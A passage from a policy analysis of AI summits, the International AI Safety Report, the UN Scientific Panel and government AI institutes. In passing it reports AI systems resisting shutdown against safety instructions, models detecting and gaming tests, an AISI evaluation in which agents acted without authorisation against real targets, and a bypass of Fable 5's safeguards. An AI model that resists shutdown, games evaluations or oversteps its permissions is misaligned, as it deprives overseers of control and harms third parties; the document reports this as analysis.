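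In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework describing how it meets the Californian and European rules. It also kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues consider more comprehensive. A company with two documents can put the legal minimum in one and its more ambitious promises in the other, where they may be harder to enforce.

Seoul's link to the American laws is less direct than its link to the EU Code. State legislators could have taken the idea of a framework from the companies that had one before the summit. But the number of companies with a framework rose from three to a dozen, mostly after Seoul, and it is easier to require something that more companies already do. The summit therefore plausibly made the laws easier to pass, even if legislators never consulted its text.

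Axios described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a durable alternative. That is right about commitment IV, because the laws are better at making companies publish plans and report accidents than at making them stop. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most measures to manage risk were still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions were turning some of them into legal requirements. The companies' later promises, in New Delhi and in the Paris Call, do not fill this gap.

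### Evidence that would settle the question

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from documents the companies wrote. The Future of Life Institute's index lists Anthropic and Meta as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. Anthropic's entry is based on its own answer to a survey. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a vague framework is careful in practice, or whether one with a detailed framework follows it.

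Independent audits could show whether companies kept the promises they made in Seoul. An auditor would need to see test results, internal messages about release decisions and models that the company uses only internally. Access to internal models matters because OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its flagship model finished only after a period of broad internal use. METR has worked with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI on trial risk assessments, so such access is possible. Auditors also need to be free to publish unfavorable findings, but none of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had promised in its framework to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

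Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a promise, companies report what they did to keep it. They want these reports to help clarify what companies would have done without the promise. For Seoul, internal plans from early 2024 would help clarify this. If Amazon or Microsoft had no plan before May 2024 to write a framework and began one because of the Paris deadline, the Seoul summit deserves the credit.

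The promises would be tested hardest if a model reached a threshold, its safeguards proved inadequate and a rival was about to release something similar. If a company then held its model back and cited commitment IV, supporters of voluntary promises would have the evidence they lack. Anthropic did part of this in 2026, when it restricted access to Mythos, a model that could autonomously find and exploit unknown software flaws. But the company acted on its own judgement of the danger and did not need the Seoul text as a reason.

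Enforcement will also provide evidence. If California fines a company for violating its framework, the case could make internal records public and show how large the penalty is for breaking a promise. If Mistral and Zhipu AI, which never published frameworks, do so only once a law requires it, that would be a strong sign that they acted because of the law rather than the commitment they signed in Seoul.

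## Whether the scientific reports and safety institutes have informed policy

People who want to check an AI company's promises mostly have to rely on what the company publishes. Since 2023 governments have tried to reduce this dependence by asking independent experts to review the research on AI, first through the AI summits and then through the UN. Some have also set up institutes that test models directly. Supporters of both sets of meetings consider this shared science the meetings' most lasting product. It has outlasted several hosts and governments, but it was meant to inform decisions, and it is much harder to find decisions that it changed.

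### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley wanted evidence to guide important decisions about general-purpose AI. More than 30 people write the International AI Safety Report under Bengio's leadership, and over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, according to Bengio and colleagues. The writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations.

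Governments nominate the members of an advisory panel. For the 2026 edition, the nominators included 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Panel members comment only on technical matters in a draft, and the writers decide what to do with the comments. Civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also review drafts. This procedure prevents any government or company from vetoing an inconvenient finding, but it also means that no government has accepted the findings.

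The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, so the American government, which has the most influence over frontier developers, apparently had no adviser of its own. American science is still well represented, since several of the writers and senior advisers work at universities such as MIT, Stanford and Princeton.

Britain also has a larger role in the report than the title suggests. Nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and the other five work for Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The British Crown owns the copyright. If the British government withdrew its support, another government would have to take over this work.

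### What the three editions concluded

An interim report came out on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. According to AISI, which coordinated the report, it covered progress in AI, the risks, and the points on which experts disagreed. They disagreed most about how quickly AI would improve and how likely people were to lose control of it.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report was published in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It covered a broad range of issues, including bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The report warned that governments would often have to act before they had firm evidence about a risk.

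By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues had more evidence to report:

- AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.
- Criminals and groups associated with states were using AI tools in real cyber attacks.
- Testing before release had become less reliable, because more models could tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in it.
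- At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is a fair description of the problem, but the report leaves governments to judge which mistake would be worse, as its mandate required.

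The 2026 edition also became outdated quickly. By July the UN's experts were citing a study that found the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months, and they put the number of weekly AI users at over a billion. Although a yearly report can explain how a risk works, its figures are a poor guide to what the latest model can do.

### The UN Panel's Preliminary Report

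The UN Scientific Panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) only five months after its appointment. The report's 40 authors include two Americans and two Chinese. Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The report reflects a broad consensus among the members, who did not have to agree with every point.

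The Panel studies the opportunities and dangers of AI, covering subjects from crop forecasting to children's use of chatbots. Four of its findings are directly relevant to what governments discuss at these meetings.

AI is improving faster than people's ability to measure it. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the test data that companies choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicine and aviation, where outsiders assess safety independently.

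In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models. A few firms therefore make most decisions about safeguards and release.

There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and some already do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

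People speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI works well in only a few. One machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Errors like this could leave a hospital with access to AI unable to use it safely.

The members acknowledged that they did not know whether AI's gains on individual tasks would make whole economies more productive. The evidence on jobs was mixed. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, but a Danish study found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The members also considered it poorly understood how much AI increases the risk that someone deliberately causes a pandemic.

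The Panel's remit excludes military AI, and its members have partly settled how far that exclusion reaches. They treated biological attacks by terrorists and other non-state actors as within their mandate, but left out military uses of the same technologies.

The Panel also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary promises, and found little evidence of how well any of them work in practice. This gap is especially relevant to the AI summits and the UN process. Governments have spent three years adding to the list without a reliable way to tell which instruments help.

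The report cites UNCTAD for the statement that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The original count covered only signatures on seven texts from outside the UN. The report's broader claim was already wrong when it appeared, because 163 countries sent delegations to the Global Dialogue that month.

The members also came close to giving policy advice, although their mandate was non-prescriptive. They described existing venues for talks between developers, governments and scientists, including the AI summits, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and called a permanent UN platform "one promising option". They may be right, but they were appointed by the UN and were recommending a larger role for it.

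### Are two reports one too many?

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel's Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Chair | Bengio | Bengio and Ressa |
| Membership | More than 30 writers, plus advisers and reviewers | 40 members, no more than two of any nationality |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
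| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint the members and comment at briefings |
| Timetable | An edition before each summit from 2024 to 2026 | Yearly, with briefs on particular subjects |

The two reports appeared five months apart and overlap considerably. Both cover cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the labour market. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, advised on the Safety Report. The Panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. A government that finds the same conclusion in both reports therefore does not have two independent confirmations of it.

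The Panel justifies its separate existence by arguing that other expert assessments are valuable but limited by geography, subject or a lack of continuity. The geography argument is weak against the Safety Report, because advisers from every inhabited continent worked on it. The continuity argument is stronger, because the Panel has a standing UN mandate, at least until governments review it in 2027–28, while the Safety Report depends on the goodwill of a few governments.

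Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier and dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, partly so that it would complement the Panel's work rather than repeat it. This division is sensible, and Bengio's position at the head of both the report and the Panel makes it easier to maintain. The dual role also gives one scientist unusual influence over what governments read about AI. His public support for enforceable red lines gives opponents of regulation a reason to question both reports, although his co-authors can disagree without his approval.

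Some duplication may even be useful, because if a major government weakened or closed one body, the other could carry on the work. The United States voted against the members of one and is not listed among the nominators for the other.

### The comparison with the climate panel

Supporters of a scientific body for AI often cite the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, as a model. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on the UN climate convention two years later. Its findings mattered partly because diplomats were about to negotiate a treaty and needed a common account of the problem. Governments are not negotiating a comparable treaty on AI, at the Global Dialogue or elsewhere.

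Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it harder for them to dispute the text later. They do not approve the two AI reports this way, so they can ignore them without contradicting themselves.

A faster version of the IPCC's procedure might suit AI better. For example, governments could approve one page of findings each year and leave the rest to the scientists. Even a single sentence about the reliability of safety tests would give the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue an agreed starting point. But the procedure would also give any government, including the United States and China, a chance to block that sentence.

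### From safety to security

An institute with access to a new model can produce evidence much faster than a panel that reviews published research. Sunak announced the British institute a week before Bletchley, and the American vice president, Kamala Harris, announced an American one as the summit opened. The British institute said it had begun testing models before release by February 2024. In April the two institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before deployment. They published the results only after the models were on sale, so outsiders could not use the results to judge whether the releases should go ahead.

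The British institute, the American institute and the network that governments had agreed in Seoul to form have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By February 2026 the network was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

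The institutes' missions also changed. The British government said its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US Department of Commerce told CAISI to be the industry's main contact in government for testing, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The second task makes CAISI a less obvious partner for countries that want common controls on American models.

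But the work on severe risks changed less than the new names suggest. AISI still studies whether models could copy themselves, sabotage safety research or evade human oversight. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and the programme's total funding reached £27 million. Sunak put these loss-of-control risks on the agenda at Bletchley, and AISI kept working on them while the summits moved on to investment and access.

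Britain and the United States also kept working together after the Trump administration turned against global governance. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its cyber capabilities trailed those of the leading closed American models. A test like this suits both governments' interests, so it is weak evidence of whether they would cooperate on a finding that embarrassed an American company. Britain has added partnerships with Germany and Australia.

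The network has concentrated on testing methods. In 2025 its members jointly tested AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information, and in July 2026 they met in Seoul to continue work on best practice. This work should make it easier to compare a Japanese test with a Kenyan one, but the members do not jointly decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

### What the British institute can now test

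AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute researched more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. The UK government says AISI's testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world. AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December 2026, is a good example of what the team can do.

AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that models can attack safely. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range's designers followed good security practice and did not plant a way in. A model could succeed only by finding a route they had left open unintentionally.

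Work on the range took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold for much longer.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
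|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what someone could do with a stolen copy or after getting past every safeguard, rather than what OpenAI's customers can do. No defenders were working to stop the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into, but many real companies are less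 well protected than Zero Energy was.

Few governments could run such a test, because it requires a realistic network, skilled staff and a developer willing to hand over a model without its safeguards. The UN Panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. AISI's published results give those countries information they could not produce themselves and would otherwise have to rely on OpenAI to provide.

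Testing can also be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents operated by AISI took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened its security and investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had tried to attack a software supply chain without permission. Even the best-resourced government institute lost control of a test, so any plan to set up similar institutes in many more countries would need to include strict laboratory security.

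### Did any of this change a decision?

Of the summit texts, the Seoul Ministerial Statement is the most likely to have benefited from a scientific report. Ministers adopted it five days after AISI published the interim report, and singled out models that help people make weapons or that escape human oversight. But British officials had already put misuse and loss of control on the agenda at Bletchley, before the report existed. They also coordinated the report and co-hosted the Seoul summit, so the report may have reflected their agenda more than shaped it.

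The New Delhi summit is a clearer case of a report failing to influence policy. India's technology minister, Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition that highlighted model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments. Later that month, his government issued a declaration that mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control, although Bengio presented the report's findings at the summit.

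It is too early to judge the UN Panel's effect on UN texts. In November 2026 Guterres proposed common approaches to testing, four months after the Panel reported that countries lacked comparable testing standards. But in 2024 his Advisory Body already wanted to bring evaluation standards together, so he could have had the idea without the Panel.

The reports may have influenced laws through the people who wrote them. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice while leading work on the Safety Report. The Code deals with many of the same risks, but Bengio could have brought the same ideas to both documents without either one influencing the other.

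Governments intervened in the release of frontier models in 2026, but safety institute tests were not the main reason. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and within three days an American export order forced it offline, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

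The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

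CAISI's tests plausibly helped bring the model back, though Anthropic does not say they were decisive. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the suspension as an overreaction. If its account is right, the government could have avoided much of the disruption by having CAISI compare Fable 5 with other models before issuing the order.

Two weeks after that order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the Trump administration's request. Customers needed U.S. government clearance to use it (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The request followed concerns at two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and Kratsios's, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Neither office is a testing body. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI described its own weeks of testing and said it planned to make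 the model generally available later.

AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model a few days later and rated its cyber risk "Critical", the highest level in its own framework. AISI published its results in December and said they supported that rating. An outside check on a company's assessment is valuable, and AISI's evidence would have made a lower rating much easier to challenge. In this case, though, the test confirmed what OpenAI had already decided, and the release went ahead.

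| Decision | Main known reason | Role of a government institute |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspended, June 2026 | Amazon researchers' report | None known |
| Fable 5 restored, June–July 2026 | New safeguards and talks with the government | CAISI tested the safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol limited, June 2026 | Concerns at two White House offices | None known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra released, November 2026 | OpenAI's decision | AISI tested the model beforehand |
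| British cyber warning, December 2026 | AISI's test results | Direct |

The evidence of influence is strongest for cyber defence. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, which describes a trial using frontier models to defend government systems, also cites AISI's evaluations. Outside government, a commentator in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* used AISI's estimate that AI's offensive cyber abilities were doubling every four months to urge business leaders to act.

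AISI probably also helps companies find and fix vulnerabilities before many people use their systems. Outsiders rarely see these fixes, which a company can make quickly and without admitting that its original safeguards were inadequate. The claim that AISI helps in this way comes from the UK government department that runs it, but it is plausible, because developers would have little reason to keep giving the institute access if they learned nothing from it.

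These successes all concern how people protect themselves from AI or how companies repair their safeguards. AISI can warn a hospital that a new model could break into its network, but it has no legal power to keep that model off the market. A drug company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell a drug, whereas an AI developer that lets AISI test its model can release the model regardless of the results.

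## Whether an agenda survives a change of host

British officials made severe risks the main focus of the Bletchley summit, but governments left them out of the New Delhi Declaration 27 months later. This broke no rule, because the AI summit series has no charter that sets its subject and no secretariat to remind a new host of earlier promises.

Velasco and colleagues consider the lack of formal structure one of the early summits' strengths and think each meeting built on the last. Sceptics can answer that each host starts again with whatever suits it. The promise that governments made in Seoul about risk thresholds for frontier AI is a good test of who is right, because its deadline fell under a different host.

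### The promise on risk thresholds

Companies set their own thresholds and can loosen them, as Google and xAI did. A threshold that governments agreed on would be harder for one company to change and would give every country the same warning sign.

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks become severe without adequate safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They also listed factors an assessor might consider, including how well a model's safeguards withstand attack, how people might misuse the model and how widely it is used.

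The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made this sound firmer. It described an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", a phrase the ministers had not used. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The ministers had only hoped to consider proposals, and they had not decided who would write them.

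### What happened to it in Paris and New Delhi

The OECD took up much of the work, although the Seoul statement does not mention it. In the summer of 2024 it held a public consultation, announced in its *Seeking your views*. The OECD asked whether thresholds should depend on the computing power used to train a model, and what a developer should have to do once a model exceeds a threshold. Researchers also surveyed 166 experts and presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group in November (OECD, 2025). That month the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) also cited the Bletchley and Seoul commitments.

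Ministers could therefore have discussed thresholds in Paris. Instead, the British institute and the OECD held an expert panel on 7 February 2025, three days before the main summit. Nine months earlier, ministers had planned to identify thresholds, but the OECD's notice for the panel, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, describes the question as whether thresholds "could be a useful way" to express a shared understanding of risk.

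The panel also came too late to influence the summit's text. On the same day, EU officials sent member governments the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) as the text "to be adopted", with only a minor change to the title. In it, governments noted the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits but did not set any thresholds or plan further work on them.

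France had a separate working group on AI governance, with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. It met for seven months to map what AI governance needs to cover, including safety frameworks. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, called the talks on making standards and policies compatible "inconclusive" in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

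The group also compiled a review of existing initiatives, based on reports from the organisations running them. The rapporteurs did not publish it because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to verify those reports. They left it for the group's members, the organisations concerned and those leading the follow-up to the Global Digital Compact. A standing secretariat with a mandate to check such claims might have been able to publish it.

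Abhishek Singh, one of the co-chairs, worked for India's technology ministry, so the next host had first-hand knowledge of this work. But the New Delhi Declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, mentions neither the group's map nor risk thresholds.

Different membership does not explain why the thresholds disappeared. Of the 27 states that adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. France and India had both adopted the Seoul statement before they hosted their own summits. Evidently, a government that has adopted a text is not obliged to put its subject on the agenda when it later hosts.

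### Where the work went

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* appeared in August 2025, six months after the Paris deadline. It states that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. It also lists laws and standards in which thresholds play a key role: the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, a risk management framework from the American standards agency NIST, and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894.

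The Seoul summit had little to do with most of these. The NIST framework and the ISO standard date from 2023, and EU lawmakers had settled the AI Act's main terms before the summit. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. Regulators can apply this threshold before anyone has tested the model, but it is a crude measure of danger because better training methods can produce the same capabilities with less computing power.

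The idea returned to international politics in September 2026, when the Finnish–Norwegian call proposed an institution to convene states whenever models cross capability thresholds. The call's signatories had not chosen any thresholds either.

The change of host was probably only one reason for this outcome. Researchers had no settled answer to give ministers, nine months was a short time to find one, and the Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit. But other projects from the first two summits survived the same changes. The International AI Safety Report had a chair and a secretariat paid to produce it, the safety institutes had staff, and the promise to publish safety frameworks applied to named companies. No person or organisation was responsible for delivering the threshold proposals to ministers. Summit promises therefore seem most likely to survive when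 someone outside the summit is responsible for carrying them out.

### The four declarations compared

The comparison below uses the Seoul Ministerial Statement rather than the leaders' declaration because the group of states behind the statement was about as large as Bletchley's.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | "Catastrophic" harm, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Chemical and biological weapons, evading human oversight | None named | None named |
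| Testing | Developers should test, and governments should build testing tools | Outside evaluation and common testing guidelines | No plan | Shared tools and benchmarks, use voluntary |
| Company duties | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety | Same responsibility reaffirmed | Earlier voluntary commitments noted | Importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" recognised |
| Access | Help for developing countries to build capacity | Resources for small firms and researchers, joint work with developing countries | First of six priorities | First of seven pillars, and a theme of others |
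| Energy | Clean energy as a use of AI | Low-power chips and efficient data centres encouraged | Sustainability a priority | Energy-efficient AI part of a pillar |
| Endorsers | 28 states and the EU | 27 states and the EU | 58 states | 90 states, the EU and IFAD |

Severe risk and company responsibility received less attention after Britain stopped hosting, but energy received more. At Bletchley, energy came up only as something AI could help with. By the New Delhi summit, governments were writing about AI's "growing demands" on energy and natural resources. A subject can therefore survive several changes of host, and even gain attention, without a secretariat.

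A subject is more likely to survive a change of host if each host has its own reason to keep it. South Korea has a large chip industry, and its science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, promised in Seoul to share successful examples of low-power AI chips. France wanted to attract data centres with its nuclear electricity, and India wanted AI that poorer users could afford. Hosts have less to gain from addressing severe risks, which also requires governments to make demands of powerful companies.

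The growing number of endorsers is weak evidence of growing support, because Britain limited its invitations while India delayed its declaration to collect more signatures.

The comparison also covers only what the declarations say. The British institute's testing became much more sophisticated while testing was disappearing from the declarations. Companies made their main promises in separate documents in Seoul and New Delhi, so the declarations understate what the hosts asked of companies. Only the drafts and the negotiators' notes could show why a subject is missing from a final text. The Indian government may never have proposed a passage on severe risks, or another government may have objected to one.

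### Proposals to make the series last

Velasco and colleagues warned before the Paris summit that political attention could wane and the series could lose its focus, and they proposed giving it more structure. One of them, Henry de Zoete, had led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit and co-led its negotiations for Seoul. He knew how much the summits depend on improvisation, but he also had a stake in seeing Britain's agenda continue.

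Hosts could be chosen in four ways, each of which has a cost:

| Way to choose hosts | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation, as in the G7 | Everyone knows who is next | A country's turn may come when it is unprepared or the subject does not suit it |
| Bidding, as for UN climate conferences | Hosts are committed and have the money | Favours rich countries and can cause political disputes |
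| Rotation between regions | Wider representation | Regions differ in their resources and interests |
| Joint hosting, as in Seoul | Countries share the expense and the knowledge | Co-hosts may disagree and block each other |

The memo recommends choosing hosts two years in advance, through bidding within a rotation of regions. Early notice would help any host prepare but would not by itself keep a subject on the agenda.

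One option is a small standing team of officials who would stay on from one summit to the next, alongside staff appointed by the host. They could keep records, manage handovers and track earlier promises. They would need continuous funding and might respond more slowly than a team that answers only to the host. A full secretariat would offer more continuity but would need long negotiations. Its location would also matter. China, for instance, is not a member of the OECD and might not trust a secretariat housed there.

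The memo proposes that the previous, current and next hosts draw up a shared agenda covering about 18 months, much as three successive presidencies do in the EU. A committee of leading AI countries would also keep a longer-term roadmap up to date. This would make the summit series more predictable. But three governments would have to agree, the most powerful of them could dominate, and a host would have less room to respond to new events.

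With interim meetings, a core group of countries would review technical progress and earlier commitments between the annual summits. The extra meetings would add work for the organisers and expense for poorer participants, and would give countries outside the core group another reason to feel like second-class members.

The thresholds case suggests that an interim meeting or a standing team would help more than joint planning by hosts. An interim meeting in late 2024 could have put the OECD's preliminary results before ministers while there was still time to draft a proposal. A standing team could have warned the French hosts that nobody was writing one. Successive hosts already worked together, with Britain co-hosting Seoul and India co-chairing Paris, but the promise was still forgotten.

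### The case for leaving hosts free

The memo contains a good argument against too much structure. Velasco and colleagues write that the main challenge is to keep governments' political will, and that this matters more than any particular design. A head of government will spend more time and prestige on a summit that serves national priorities than on one that merely carries out someone else's plan. Negotiators can then use the summit's visibility to win promises from others.

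The host's freedom to set the agenda also helped the cause that the memo wants to protect. Britain could devote its 2023 summit to catastrophic risks because it did not need a committee's approval. If a roadmap had bound later hosts to that subject, India might have declined to host, and many of the countries that came to New Delhi would have had less reason to attend. A future host can use the same freedom to put severe risks back on the agenda.

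On balance, hosts should keep control of their agendas, but they should have to account for promises made at earlier summits. A small standing team could publish a list of these promises before each summit, with the status of each one. This would cost a few salaries and would not force a subject on any host. Some governments would dislike the list because it would embarrass those that had done nothing. Restricting bids to host to a core group of leading AI countries would be worse, because it would make the series less legitimate without making hosts any more likely to keep old promises.

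The case for interim meetings has strengthened since the memo appeared. Just over six months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, almost nine between Seoul and Paris, and a year between Paris and New Delhi. The gap before Geneva will be 16 months, longer than the yearly interval the memo recommended.

Governments have adopted some of the other ideas informally. Swissinfo (2026) reported that Switzerland prepared its bid with India and that President Parmelin said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates. The three countries could therefore plan together without new rules.

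### Preparations for Geneva

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The ministry for environment, transport, energy and communications, headed by Albert Rösti, leads the work, and Fabiola Gianotti coordinates the preparations. She ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, so she has long experience of getting governments to fund shared science.

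The Swiss government wants partnerships and initiatives with "a lasting impact beyond the summit", according to the Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). But its estimate of 6 million francs is for the main event. Any initiative launched there will need support from someone else or from a later Swiss budget to continue.

The two priorities for the 2027 Geneva summit are prosperity from AI and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Swiss officials have described them differently to different audiences. In June 2025, the Swiss Federal Council hoped that a summit would highlight international law and fundamental rights. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, Rösti spoke for about 40 countries about arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports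 that he also said Switzerland would stress the participation of developing countries in 2027.

At a business forum in Bern that September, he said the most important goal was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) adds that he expected business and research to lead innovation and the state to be responsible for trust. He acknowledged that no country could on its own answer many of the open questions about regulation. Like Macron and Modi, he plans to use the summit to promote his country's industry.

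Frontier safety is not one of the published priorities. "Safe use" could include it, but the phrase fits a hospital's choice of software better than a developer's decision to release a model that can break into company networks. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the second priority as covering the development of AI as well as its use, which would make frontier safety easier to include. BAKOM says the framework should stay open to new developments.

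The Swiss government is collecting ideas through a series of events called Road to Geneva. One official event in November 2026, C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), dealt with dependence on American and Chinese AI. Its organisers said American export controls on frontier models had made this dependence "concrete and urgent". A consultation held before the series had received 55 written submissions by April, and two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate its roundtable, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026).

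The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes a workshop where five regional groups considered what would make summit commitments meaningful and how to hold governments and companies to them. Switzerland could start with one it has already made. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the next two hosts, both adopted the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which governments planned to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit.

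## Whether a meeting of all states can reach decisions

The host of the UN's Global Dialogue cannot quietly drop a subject, because the General Assembly fixed the themes in resolution 79/325. But all 193 member states have a say in the results, so they may agree on very little. The only test of this so far is the first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

### Two days in Geneva

The ambassadors of two small states, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, co-chaired the session. Beforehand, López presented it as a universal forum that would aim for tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

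The UN (2026) announced in June that six months of consultations had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. Over half came from Asia and Africa (Aneja and Gupta, 2026, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). This split matters because only governments can turn the Dialogue's themes into commitments between states.

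The programme had four themes: the opportunities and wider effects of AI; the gaps between countries in capacity and access; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights, including transparency and human oversight. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows the first two discussions running at the same time, so a government that sent one person had to choose between them.

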